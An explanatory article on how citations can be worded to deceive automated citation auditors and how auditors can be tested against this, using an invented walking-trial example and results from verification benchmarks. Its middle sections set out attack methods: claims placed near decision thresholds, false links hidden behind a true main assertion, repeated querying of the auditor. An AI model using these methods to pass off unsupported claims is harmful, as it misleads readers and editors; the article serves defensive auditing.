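# Citations crafted to deceive automated verifiers, and how citation auditors can resist them

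## How an automated citation auditor decides, and what a deceiver can change

A citation auditor is a system that finds the source a text cites, compares it with the statement that cites it (the citing claim) and returns a verdict, which a person may then review. It looks for miscitations, which are citations whose source does not support the citing claim or is not valid evidence for it. According to *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Halil Kilicoglu proposed automating this work for biomedicine in 2018, and Janina Sarol and co-workers built an early version in 2024. Language models have since made such systems more capable, but also more necessary, because the same models produce fluent text with references that nobody has opened.

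Most of this work assumes that miscitations are accidents, as when an author misremembers a paper or copies a reference from someone else's list. An adversarial miscitation is deliberately worded or placed so that an auditor will not flag it. Someone might write one to give a false health claim a respectable source, or to get an overstated result past a journal's screening. What they can achieve depends on what the auditor computes.

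### Four questions, one of which needs inference

An auditor has to establish whether the source exists, whether it is the work the reference names, whether its text is available, and whether it supports the citing claim.

An automated auditor checks whether a cited work exists, and whether the reference identifies it correctly, by looking it up. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) splits each reference into title, authors, venue, year and identifier, retrieves the matching record from scholarly databases, and passes the reference only if every field agrees. It matches titles strictly but allows normal variation in authors' names and some difference in venue and year, since a preprint often appears later in a journal.

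Language models without such a procedure have a mixed record. *GhostCite* (2026) gave 13 models 100 references each, half of them genuine. Even with web search, the models classified only 38% correctly, which is worse than chance. Newer models do far better. In *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91% of false references without looking anything up, but it also flagged 15% of the genuine ones. A database tool that passed only its unresolved cases to a language model caught 99% and wrongly flagged 4%. This last result is an upper bound because the same team designed the tool and the test together.

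References to works that do not exist are still fairly rare, though they get most of the publicity. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references and estimated that the share that were invented in August 2025 ranged from 0.21% on bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, to 1.91% on SSRN, which mainly serves the social sciences and law.

*BibAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, January 2026) describes an auditor that sorts references into three groups by how much of the source it can find. If it finds the full text, or an open copy whose title, authors and abstract match closely enough, it compares the text with the claim. If it finds a stable record but no text, typically because of a paywall, it relies on how other papers describe the source when they cite it, a method called the Evidence Committee. If it finds no plausible match, it reports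 a ghost citation.

No database records whether a paper supports the claim it is cited for. A reference can resolve to a paper that contains nothing about the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) measured how often citations in AI-written text support their claims. Of 4,649 citations whose identifiers resolved, 37.4% fully supported the sentence they were attached to, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% led to the wrong paper. A language model made those judgments, and a second one put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%, so the exact figures are uncertain.

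### Support as natural-language inference

Natural-language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or leaves it open (labeled neutral). In citation checking, the premise is a passage from the source and the hypothesis is the citing claim.

The verifier is the model inside the auditor that makes this judgment. It may be a small model trained only for NLI, or a large language model prompted with the same question. An NLI model returns a probability for each label, and the auditor uses the probability of entailment as a support score, which it compares with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a citation that scores 0.7 passes and one that scores 0.3 fails. The decision boundary is the set of cases that score exactly at the threshold, where the verdict changes.

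A false acceptance is an unsupported citation that the auditor passes. A false flag is a supported citation that the auditor marks as unsupported. The catch rate is the share of unsupported citations that the auditor flags. A higher threshold usually raises both the catch rate and the number of false flags. Some auditors can also abstain by returning "undecidable".

A source can entail a sentence and still be a poor citation for it. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, give the example of a science-fiction film script cited for a sentence about inertia. The script entails the sentence, so the citation gets full marks for support, although a physics textbook would be a better source. When they compared automatic scores with people's ratings of citations in AI-generated answers, a standard NLI measure correlated with the ratings at 0.41. Their own measure, which also takes into account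 the uncited sources and the rest of the answer, reached 0.73. The raters were told to weigh redundancy and credibility as well as support, so part of the gap reflects those instructions.

The rest of this discussion uses an invented example. Suppose that 60 adults aged 65 to 80 joined a twelve-week trial of evening walks. They could all attend as often as they liked, and there was no comparison group. Those who attended regularly slept on average 24 minutes a night longer than the rest. This is only an association, because people who already slept well may have come more often. Average blood pressure also fell over the twelve weeks, including among regular walkers, but it fell no further in people who slept longer. Here are five ways of citing this trial.

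| Version | Citing claim | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Among 60 adults aged 65 to 80, those who regularly attended evening walks slept 24 minutes a night longer than the rest. | None |
| Changed number | Among 60 adults aged 65 to 80, those who regularly attended evening walks slept 42 minutes a night longer than the rest. | The difference was 24 minutes |
| Dropped limit | People who regularly attend evening walks sleep 24 minutes a night longer than those who do not. | The trial covered only adults aged 65 to 80 |
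| Causal upgrade | In adults aged 65 to 80, regular evening walks lengthen sleep by 24 minutes a night. | The trial found an association |
| False relation | Among 60 adults aged 65 to 80, regular walkers slept longer, and their blood pressure fell as a result. | Both facts are true, the link between them is false |

All four false versions share most of their words with the faithful one, so a search for related passages will find the right part of the paper for each. The verifier can catch them only by detecting two swapped digits, a missing phrase, a stronger verb or the words "as a result".

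### How BibAgent checks a source it can read

BibAgent narrows down the cited paper's text in stages, running the steps that need less compute first. It converts the citing and cited papers into structured text and matches each citation marker to its entry in the reference list. Then it splits the cited paper into paragraphs. An embedding model turns the citing sentence and each paragraph into vectors, and BibAgent keeps the ten paragraphs whose vectors are closest to the sentence's by cosine similarity, a measure of the angle between them. A slower model, which processes the sentence and a paragraph together, re-ranks these ten and keeps three.

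A window of three consecutive sentences then slides across each of the three paragraphs, one sentence at a time, so that a paragraph of ten sentences yields eight windows. Each window becomes a premise, with the citing sentence as the hypothesis. The NLI model is DeBERTa-v3-large, a publicly available model that Li and colleagues used without any further training on miscitations. From all the windows the system takes two numbers:

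- *M*<sub>E</sub>, the highest probability of entailment that any window gives;
- *M*<sub>C</sub>, the highest probability of contradiction that any window gives.

The citation counts as correct if *M*<sub>E</sub> is above 0.9 and as a miscitation if *M*<sub>C</sub> is above 0.9. Either result ends the check, so one window can be enough for a claim to pass without reaching the stronger model used later.

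When both numbers are low, or when they conflict, BibAgent adds the sentences before and after the citing sentence to the hypothesis and runs the NLI model again. If the result is still unclear, BibAgent sends the case and the three paragraphs to a large reasoning model, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model answers five times, with some randomness in its sampling, and BibAgent takes the most common verdict. The five runs form a panel, the general term for several verifiers, or several runs of one, whose verdicts are combined by a voting rule. The confidence score is the share of runs that agree. If it is below 0.6, meaning fewer than three of the five runs agree, BibAgent abstains and shows its evidence to a person.

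The funnel exists largely to save money. In Li and colleagues' tests, it used 45% to 79% fewer tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) than giving the same model the whole cited paper. It also detected and explained more errors.

### Five kinds of miscitation

When BibAgent finds a miscitation, another language model assigns it to one of five categories. The system checks the categories in a fixed order and stops at the first one that applies, so each miscitation gets a single label.

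1. Attribution and traceability: could a reader find the right source and author from the reference? Invented works fail here, as do results credited to the wrong paper.
2. Citation validity: is the source itself disqualified as evidence? It may be retracted or obsolete, or it may be a review that the author cites as if it were the original experiment.
3. Content misrepresentation: does the source, read in context, contain what the claim attributes to it? This covers contradictions, selective quotation, omitted qualifiers and findings wrongly run together.
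4. Scope extrapolation: does the claim carry a sound conclusion outside the population, setting or task in which the researchers established it?
5. Evidence characterization: does the claim overstate the type or strength of the evidence, for instance by turning a correlation into a cause?

Experts can apply the scheme fairly consistently. Li and colleagues had three experts independently label each of 500 examples, and their average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.73, where 1 is perfect. The experts chose "other" in 4.2% of their judgments.

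NLI mainly helps an auditor check content, scope and evidence. It doesn't help with validity, because a retracted paper can still entail a citing claim word for word. An auditor can detect the retraction only by looking up the paper's status.

In the walking trial, the changed number and the false relation misrepresent content, and the causal upgrade mischaracterizes the evidence. The dropped limit is harder to place because omitting a qualifier belongs under content, but the resulting overgeneralization belongs under scope.

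He and colleagues grade by severity instead. They count a citation as a major error if the source is unrelated, does not discuss the proposition, or states the opposite, or if the citing text misreports the source's values or interpretation. A claim that has some real support but goes further than the source is a minor error. The changed number is therefore major, while the dropped limit and the causal upgrade are both minor. Medical reviewers have often graded the other way, treating a slightly wrong figure as minor. The disagreement matters for security because He and colleagues advise users to look first at citations labeled "major error". Users would therefore check a deceptive citation with some real support later, if at all, even though a false causal claim could mislead a doctor more badly than a wrong number of minutes.

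### How common ordinary miscitation is

The best current estimate of how often citing claims are wrong comes from medicine. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) pooled 46 studies in which people had compared a total of 32,074 citing claims with their sources. They found that 16.9% of the claims were wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). Major errors, which seriously misrepresent the source, came to 8.0%, minor errors to 7.8%, and citations of papers that merely repeat someone else's finding to 5.3%. These subtypes do not add up to the total because fewer studies reported them. The overall rate has not improved since the 1980s. It varies widely between studies, and Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%.

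An older, higher total of 25.4% still circulates, from Jergas and Baethge (2015), *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*. Much of the difference comes from the choice of denominator. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, pointed out that many studies had divided the number of wrong claims by the number of references, although authors often cite one reference several times. Dividing by the number of claims gave 14.5%. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated their 2015 set with adjusted denominators, the total was 17.0%.

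There is less evidence outside medicine, but it points the same way. Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025), in *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, showed 2,648 researchers a real citation of their own work and asked whether it was accurate. The error rate was 16.6%, with no significant difference between disciplines. The researchers knew the cited work better than other readers would, but they may also have been touchy about it. Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, found an error rate of 25% in a sample of 250 citations. A reasonable working estimate is that one in six citations contains an error and one in twelve contains a serious one.

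Machine counts should not replace these figures. Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu, in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*, ran a language model over 2,898 citations, and it marked 34% as erroneous. On citations that people had already labelled, the same procedure caught only 113 of 220 errors and gave the right verdict 69% of the time. A count from a tool with that record includes false flags and misses real errors.

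At these rates, a paper with 45 citing claims would contain seven or eight faulty ones, three or four of them serious. A deliberate miscitation would therefore sit among several honest mistakes. If an auditor flags it, the author can claim carelessness, and nothing in the citation itself will prove it was deliberate.

### What a deceiver can change

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), a survey, separates attacks on the claim from attacks on the evidence, in which the attacker leaves the claim alone and alters or adds documents for the system to find. Attacks on the evidence are usually harder against a citation auditor than against a fact-checker, because the auditor goes to one named source, usually a published paper that the attacker cannot edit, while a fact-checker searches an open pool of documents in which an attacker may be able to plant something.

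That leaves the wording of the claim as the easiest thing for a deceiver to change. All four false versions of the walking trial do this, and the attacker needs control only of their own text. Ordinary academic prose can mislead verifiers even without ill intent, and He and colleagues describe three features of citing claims that do so. A claim may include material that the source was never meant to support, or describe the finding from a different perspective than the source does. It may also pack several propositions into one sentence, so that the retrieved evidence covers only some of them and the verdict reflects only part of the claim. A deceiver could produce any of these features deliberately.

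He et al.'s remedy is to rewrite the claim in a plain standard form before searching for evidence. They tested 18 classifiers on 144 citations from library and information science, scoring them by macro F1, an average over the three verdicts (accurate, minor error, major error) that reflects both catching errors and avoiding false alarms. With rewriting, the average score rose from 0.44 to 0.56 for small trained models and from 0.47 to 0.56 for large language models. The best fully automatic set-up reached 0.69. The test left out the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so 0.69 is not an upper limit, but it suggests how error-prone inexpensive verifiers were in 2026 even when nobody was trying to deceive them.

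A deceiver can also choose a source that suits the false claim. The auditor cannot read the text of a paywalled paper, and the decisive passage is harder to retrieve from a long paper whose caveats are far from its headline result. Li and colleagues saw similar failures, with no deception involved, when they gave language models whole papers. The errors clustered where the evidence ran across several sentences with limitations attached, or was in dense paragraphs among other findings. An attacker may also have written the source, for example as a preprint. They then control both the claim and the evidence, and the source may genuinely support the claim. Checking entailment cannot expose this, because the fault is in the source.

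Shaping the surrounding literature takes the most effort and helps a deceiver only where the auditor relies on other papers, as BibAgent does for sources it cannot read. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a cruder method, adversarial formatting, can defeat the software that parses the document, so that the auditor misses miscitations it never extracted properly.

How well any of this works depends on what the attacker knows. Someone who knows nothing about the verifier can only guess, perhaps by staying close to the source's own words. Someone who knows its type can test wordings on a similar model and hope that the result carries over. For BibAgent's early exit, such a test could be quite exact, because the NLI model is public and the paper gives the threshold. An attacker who can query the auditor itself does not need to understand it. They can submit one wording after another and keep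 whichever passes, and they learn something even from a bare verdict. Li and colleagues propose that authors run BibAgent on their drafts before submission, as a "citation firewall". This would help honest authors fix mistakes, but it would also let dishonest ones test their wordings on the auditor itself.

An attacker may succeed even if the auditor abstains. BibAgent passes its undecided cases to a person, which is a real obstacle if an editor has time to check them. But if the journal treats "undecidable" as "no problem found", an abstention works as an acceptance. The attacker then has more options, since any wording or source that prevents the verifier from reaching a decision can work.

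Li and colleagues warn that sophisticated actors could attack BibAgent by "crafting miscitations that sit near decision boundaries" or by exploiting known blind spots in NLI models and in the choice of witnesses for the Evidence Committee. BibAgent's explicit boundaries are a support score of 0.9 at the early exit and agreement of 0.6 among the runs of the reasoning model. Li and colleagues recommend conservative deployment, continuous monitoring and human oversight, but they did not test such attacks. They call the errors in their benchmark "adversarial", meaning that a language model wrote them to be difficult, working from the cited paper and the five categories. The model did not adjust the errors in response to any auditor's verdicts.

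Nobody appears to have documented a real case of an author wording a scholarly citation to get past an automated auditor, or to have published a direct test of such an attack. The absence of cases is weak evidence of safety, because a successful one would look much like an ordinary mistake. Two studies have tested related attacks. Kim and colleagues included references hand-built to evade particular checks, but their benchmark covers only bibliographic details, so it tests whether a cited work exists and is correctly identified, not whether it supports the claim. Guo (2026), in *CiteShade*, showed that an attacker can make an AI system's answer cite a trusted source that does not support it. Most experiments on wording a claim to fool a verifier come from fact-checking, where the claims are typically shorter and the attacker often controls more of the evidence than someone citing a published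 paper would.

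## Testing the verifier for known weaknesses

An auditor's operator can find what its verifier misses before a deceiver does by testing the verifier on known kinds of false claims, along with true claims about the same sources. Research on natural language inference (NLI) suggests which kinds to try, because models have made some of these mistakes since at least 2018.

### What misled earlier models

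The NLI models of 2018 to 2020 owed part of their high benchmark scores to clues that have little to do with inference. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) gives a short history. In 2018 two teams, led by Suchin Gururangan and Adam Poliak, showed that a classifier could often recover the right label from the hypothesis alone. In 2019 Thomas McCoy and co-workers published HANS, a test that exposes models that rely on shared words or similar sentence structure, and found that such models could still score well on ordinary benchmarks. Also in 2019, Tal Schuster and co-workers found similar clues in FEVER, a large fact-checking dataset. Models that read only its claims were competitive with models that also read the evidence.

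*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that in SNLI, a widely used NLI dataset, words such as "not", "nobody" and "never" tend to mark contradictions. A model that learns this pattern may reject true claims that contain a negation and accept false ones that do not. Models had trouble with numbers for a different reason. According to *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025), Eric Wallace and co-workers found in 2019 that the vectors language models used to represent words captured numerical size inconsistently.

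### Which of these weaknesses persist

Large language models still mishandle negation in some tasks. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarizes several years of tests, in which fine-tuning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that recent models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases after "not" was added to the question, for instance by naming Madrid as a city that is not the capital of Spain. Those models were answering from memory. Verifiers, which have the source in front of them, do much better. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found that verifiers rejected nearly all claims that stated the opposite of the truth.

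Strong models also catch most simple changes to numbers. Aarnes and Setty took true claims from fact-checking sites, altered the numbers to make the claims false, and asked models to judge them against the same evidence. GPT-5 rejected 89% of the claims in which a random number of the same length replaced the right one, such as 42 minutes instead of 24. Older models had more trouble when the false number was spelled out in words. GPT-4o rejected 91% of false numbers in digits but only 73% in words, while GPT-5 still rejected 86% in words. According to *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), a likely cause is that a model can rely on shared wording when it should compare quantities.

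Two other alterations worked far better. GPT-5 rejected only 33% of the claims in which a percentage had gained a minus sign, and 20% of those in which "#" characters hid the number. These results are less alarming than they look, because the first rests on 51 claims and the second counts a claim as false when it has merely stopped stating a number, which many readers would call incomplete. Both alterations would also look odd to anyone who read the paper. However, GPT-5 accepted only 76% of the unaltered true claims, so some of its success with false numbers reflects general strictness.

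Verifiers can still be misled by overlap of topic, a subtler form of word overlap. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) corrupted real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs in controlled ways, replacing some with an unrelated case and pointing others to the wrong page of the right case. Fourteen model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the citations to an unrelated case, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong-page citations in court opinions and 52% to 83% of those in briefs.

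The wrong page usually concerns the same dispute and uses the same legal vocabulary, and the models often treated this overlap as support. In roughly two-thirds of the wrong-page citations that GPT-5 missed, its explanation said that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that is not there. In one case it accepted a page about competition among Atlantic City casinos as the source of a quotation about reading statements in context. A person who reviewed only the explanation would probably have accepted the citation too.

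The true catch rates may be somewhat higher than these, because a wrong page can support a claim by chance. In a small check, legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time. The result still applies well to scholarly citations, because an auditor such as BibAgent first selects the source paragraphs that most resemble the citing claim. Its verifier therefore nearly always receives text on the right topic.

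Clues in the claim alone now matter mostly because language models write so many of the test claims. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on SNLI and shown only the hypothesis correctly labeled 64% to 72% of SNLI's own examples, but 82% to 88% of examples written by GPT-4. A verifier could therefore do well on a model-written test partly by recognizing patterns in how models write false sentences, and a human deceiver's claims may lack those patterns.

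### Checking every part of a claim, or only the most prominent

Most citing claims assert several things at once, and a verifier can go wrong by checking just one of them. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, give this weakness a formal definition. They call each thing that a claim asserts a constraint. Let *C* be the set of constraints *c*<sub>1</sub>, …, *c*<sub>n</sub> in a claim, and let *E* be the set of pieces of evidence in the source, such as sentences or table cells. A verifier that checks everything follows this rule:

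accept ⇔ for every *c*<sub>i</sub> in *C* there is a subset *S*<sub>i</sub> of *E* such that *S*<sub>i</sub> ⊨ *c*<sub>i</sub>

The symbol ⊨ means "entails". Different constraints may draw on different evidence, and some may need several pieces together, but a single unsupported constraint is enough to reject the claim. This is a form of the closed-world assumption in logic, under which missing evidence counts against a claim.

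The shortcut is salient-constraint checking. The most salient constraint, here written *c*<sub>s</sub>, is the one that the evidence addresses most directly. In practice it is the claim's main assertion, which a reader can check against a single passage. The rule shrinks to:

accept ⇔ there is a piece of evidence *e* in *E* such that *e* ⊨ *c*<sub>s</sub>

Take the false relation from the walking trial, according to which regular walkers slept longer and their blood pressure fell as a result.

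| Constraint | What the source contains |
|---|---|
| The trial included 60 adults aged 65 to 80 | Support, in one passage |
| Regular walkers slept longer than the rest | Support, in one passage |
| Their blood pressure fell | Support, in one passage |
| The longer sleep caused the fall | Evidence against: pressure fell no further in people who slept longer |

If the second constraint is the salient one, the shortcut accepts the claim and the full check rejects it. The same happens with the dropped limit, because the 24-minute difference is real and only the age range is missing. Both rules reject the changed number because the error is in the main assertion. The result for the causal upgrade is less clear, because the false word, "lengthen", is part of the main assertion and the verdict depends on how strictly the model reads it.

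BibAgent's early exit resembles the shortcut because a single window of text can decide the result. A perfect NLI model would give a high score only if that window entailed the whole claim. But a model that scores only the main assertion would let the false relation through before the claim reached the stronger reasoning model.

Ordinary benchmarks cannot distinguish the two procedures. Their makers usually create a false claim by changing a prominent detail, such as a number, the direction of a trend or a name. The altered constraint is then *c*<sub>s</sub>, so both procedures reject the claim. Both also accept any claim that is true in every part. Because their verdicts match on every item, a high score is equally good evidence for either procedure. To tell them apart, a tester needs claims in which *c*<sub>s</sub> is true and some other constraint is false.

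Liu and colleagues built such claims from three existing benchmarks, NLI4CT (clinical trial reports), SciTab (tables from computer science papers) and SciVer (charts). They started from a true claim and had GPT-5-mini draw a graph of the reasoning behind it. The bottom layer held five facts that the source states outright. The middle layer held three statements that each combined at least two of those facts, and the top layer held three conclusions drawn from the middle layer. The model then changed one statement in the middle or top layer to make it false, left the five basic facts intact, and wrote a claim that followed from the altered graph. One of the researchers checked all 685 results by hand and kept 583.

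One of their examples concerns a breast cancer trial that admitted only Japanese women. The false claim gives the disease and the minimum tumor size correctly, then adds that women are eligible regardless of their geographic or ethnic background. A verifier can refute this from a single line of the source, without combining distant passages, but it has to check a less prominent part of the claim, much as it does with the dropped limit. The example is less like the causal upgrade and the false relation, because the instructions to GPT-5-mini ruled out causal claims.

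### How models handled these claims

All eight commercial models rejected fewer of the new false claims than of the ordinary ones, on all three benchmarks. The table gives results for four of these models, along with the share of true claims that each accepted on SciVer.

| Model | NLI4CT: ordinary → new | SciTab: ordinary → new | SciVer: ordinary → new | True claims accepted, SciVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
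| GPT-5.4 | 94.1% → 88.7% | 93.0% → 91.0% | 92.5% → 87.7% | 55.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6% → 86.2% | 92.5% → 89.5% | 94.8% → 83.1% | 52.6% |
| o4-mini | 91.1% → 76.8% | 88.0% → 77.0% | 87.8% → 63.4% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6% → 73.9% | 89.0% → 74.0% | 87.3% → 60.6% | 75.6% |

Each figure is based on about 200 claims. Gemini 3.0 Flash's fall of 26.7 points on charts is far too large to be due to chance, while GPT-5.4's fall of 5.4 points on clinical trials is about as large as its margin of error. The best evidence for a general weakness is that all 24 comparisons show a fall. To test whether the new claims were harder just because they were longer and more formal, Liu and colleagues rewrote 50 ordinary false claims per benchmark in that style. The models rejected these about as often as the originals.

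Liu and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that salient-constraint checking is the models' default procedure. A model that always used this shortcut would accept all of the new claims, but the commercial models rejected at least 51% of them (the lowest rate was GPT-4o-mini's on charts). Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, came closer to always using the shortcut. In one setting, it rejected only 27% of the new claims about tables, compared with 86.5% of the ordinary ones. The commercial models evidently check more than the main assertion much of the time, but they skip those further checks often enough for a deceiver to benefit.

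A verifier might miss the false part of a claim because it never finds the relevant facts, or because it finds them but doesn't connect them. To separate these explanations, Liu and colleagues supplied parts of the reasoning graph along with the source. Listing the basic facts did not consistently help. Results were flat on clinical trials, slightly better on tables and worse on charts. Adding the middle layer, which explains how the facts relate, improved results on all three. Adding the top layer made the models nearly perfect on trials and tables, but the graph then contained the correct conclusion, so they only had to notice that the claim differed from it. Better retrieval will therefore not be enough for an auditor, because a verifier may read both the sentence on sleep and the one on blood pressure and still accept the claimed link between them.

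### Strictness and its cost

Liu and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, telling the verifier to check everything, on Gemini 3.0 Flash. One prompt told the model to reject a claim if any part lacked support. Another added decomposition, which required the model to list the claim's parts and then judge each one. They also tested lenient versions of both prompts, which allowed rejection only if the source contradicted part of the claim.

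The strict prompts caught more false claims but also rejected more true ones. When the researchers plotted the two rates against each other, the prompts lay along a single curve, from lenient decomposition at one end to strict decomposition at the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lay on the same curve without any special prompt. Its smaller drops in the table therefore seem to come from a tendency to reject claims, which is consistent with its low acceptance of true ones. Even under the strictest prompt, Gemini rejected the new false claims less often than the ordinary ones.

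Checking a claim part by part makes a verifier more likely to reject true claims. Suppose that a verifier correctly accepts a true part 95% of the time, and that its errors on different parts are independent. A claim with four true parts then passes with probability 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or 81%. Splitting also helps only if the list of parts includes the relations between them. If someone divides the false relation into "regular walkers slept longer" and "their blood pressure fell", both statements are true and neither contains the error.

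Other experiments show the same trade-off, with some exceptions. Aarnes and Setty added examples of altered numbers to the prompt for Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode. The model then rejected 88% of false minus signs, up from 59%, but accepted 63% of unaltered true claims, down from 72%. Verma told models to confirm that the cited page itself supported the claim and contained any quoted words. In court opinions, this instruction raised the catch rate for wrong pages by 10 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, and the false-flag rate by 1 to 25 points.

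The exceptions are encouraging. With that prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 51.5% of the wrong pages in court opinions, up from 36.5%, while its false flags rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%. Turning on extended reasoning in GPT-5.4 raised its catch rate from 48.5% to 59.8% and lowered its false flags from 15.6% to 13.1%. So the single curve describes how prompts affected one model on one task, and an auditor can sometimes get a better trade-off than it shows. Both models still missed at least 40% of the wrong pages.

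### How eight judges erred on web citations

Many auditors will have to check the long, cited reports that AI systems write after searching the web. Leung and colleagues tested verifiers on one such report, the Deep-Research Citation Benchmark, which covers 25 topics, from Amtrak to Antarctic penguins. They edited about 60% of its attributed claims in one or more of 19 ways, such as changing dates, swapping causes and effects, overgeneralizing, and mixing truth with falsehood. The report yielded 624 pairs of a claim and a cited page. Six language models labeled each pair, and a human reviewer checked all the labels and settled disagreements.

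Eight models then judged whether each page supported its claim. The benchmark's main measure is F1 for supported citations, which combines the share of accepted citations that were in fact supported with the share of supported citations that the judge accepted. Scores ran from 0.649 to 0.750, and the confidence intervals all overlapped, so no judge was clearly better than another on this measure. The judges' error rates, calculated below from the published F1 scores, agreement statistics and number of supported citations, differ much more.

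| Judge | F1 | False acceptances | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.750 | 2.9% | 32.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.726 | 2.6% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.724 | 9.6% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.710 | 4.9% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.708 | 10.4% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 13.9% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.670 | 2.0% | 45.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | 2.4% | 47.0% |

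Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite have almost the same F1, but Flash Lite passed unsupported citations at nearly four times Sonnet's rate, while Sonnet flagged supported ones at nearly twice Flash Lite's rate. A deceiver would therefore much prefer to face Flash Lite. An honest author might prefer it too, because it flags fewer sound claims. In a paper with 45 citing claims, seven or eight of them faulty, a false-flag rate like that of Opus 4.6 would mark about 12 sound claims. The auditor's threshold sets the balance between these two kinds of error, and F1 alone is not enough to choose it.

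The judges rejected nearly all of the negations and about 86% of the subtlest edits (wrong attributions, understatements and partial truths). Partial truths were among the hardest to catch, probably because they are the most similar to the claims that Liu and colleagues built.

These catch rates may overstate how well the judges check citations, because many of the topics are common knowledge. One edited claim calls the Taylor series a finite sum, and a model that knows some calculus can reject it without consulting the cited page. Background knowledge would not help in the same way with a finding from an obscure trial. The false-flag rates are also less certain than they look, because they depend on only 115 supported pairs. Those pairs make up 18.4% of the total, although about 40% of the claims were unedited, which suggests that many of the original citations were poor. Two of the eight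 judges, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, had also helped to produce the labels.

### How to read MisciteBench

MisciteBench, which Li and colleagues built to test BibAgent, is better than most benchmarks at preventing verifiers from relying on prior knowledge of the cited papers. It uses one recent, highly cited paper from each of 254 subject categories. For each candidate paper, they prepared ten questions about details in its full text and asked 20 language models to answer them given only the title, authors, venue and year. They discarded the paper if any model answered even one question correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote 25 miscitations per paper, five for each of the five types of miscitation, for a total of 6,350. Each miscitation stayed in the benchmark only if experts in the field agreed on it unanimously.

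All 6,350 items are miscitations. Each comes with a corrected statement that the experts also approved, but Li and colleagues report no scores on those statements, so the published results don't show how often a system flags sound citations. A program that always answered "miscitation" would get every verdict right, though not full marks, because the metric also requires an explanation of the error that matches the approved one. But a system that explained every real error correctly would get full marks even if it also flagged half of all sound citations.

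The metric, Acc-pass@3, is generous in another way. A system makes three attempts at each item and gets credit if at least one has both the right verdict and the right explanation. An abstention counts as a failed attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of credit is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>3</sup>. A detector that succeeds on 90% of attempts then scores 99.9%, although the chance that all three attempts succeed is *p*<sup>3</sup>, or 73%. With *p* at 50%, the detector scores 87.5%, and the chance that all three attempts succeed is 12.5%.

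BibAgent with GPT-5 scored 98.8%, against 92.1% for GPT-5 reading the whole paper in a single prompt. If the three attempts on each item were independent and all items were equally hard, BibAgent's score would mean a 77% success rate per attempt. If the three attempts always succeeded or failed together, the rate would be 98.8%. The actual rate is between these, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes on hard items. By the same reasoning, plain GPT-5's rate is between 57% and 92%. These ranges overlap, so the published scores do not establish how much better BibAgent is on a single attempt, though it may well be better.

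Picking the one successful attempt out of three also requires someone who already knows the answer, and a deployed auditor has no such person. Someone trying to get a claim past the auditor may need it to fail only once. The share of items on which every attempt succeeds would be a more useful measure for security.

Comparisons within the benchmark have two smaller limitations. Three of the five items in each category are "surface" errors, which a reader can refute from one passage, and two are "deep" errors, which require the wider context of the paper. Only the deep errors are likely to reveal salient-constraint checking, but the headline score for readable sources combines both types. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which generated the miscitations, was also tested on them. It scored 95.8% when given whole papers, the second-best result of any model without BibAgent, and this score may be higher because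 the errors were in its own style.

### A test set for an auditor

Anyone who runs an auditor can build a better test for their own purposes by pairing each false claim with a true one about the same source. The walking trial shows what such a pair might look like for each class of weakness.

| Class of weakness | False claim | True claim to pair with it |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Regular walkers slept 42 minutes longer. | Regular walkers slept twenty-four minutes longer. |
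| Negation | Blood pressure fell further in people who slept longer. | Blood pressure fell no further in people who slept longer. |
| Right topic, no support | Regular walkers fell asleep sooner. | Regular walkers slept longer. |
| Missing limit | People who regularly attend evening walks sleep longer. | Among the trial's participants, aged 65 to 80, regular walkers slept longer. |
| Strength of evidence | Regular evening walks lengthen sleep in adults aged 65 to 80. | In adults aged 65 to 80, regular evening walks were associated with longer sleep. |
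| Relation between facts | Regular walkers slept longer, which lowered their blood pressure. | Regular walkers slept longer, and their blood pressure also fell over the twelve weeks. |

In the negation pair, the true claim contains the "no", so a verifier that treats negation as a sign of falsehood will get both claims wrong. The true claim about numbers uses words where the source has digits, to test whether the verifier recognizes that the quantities are the same.

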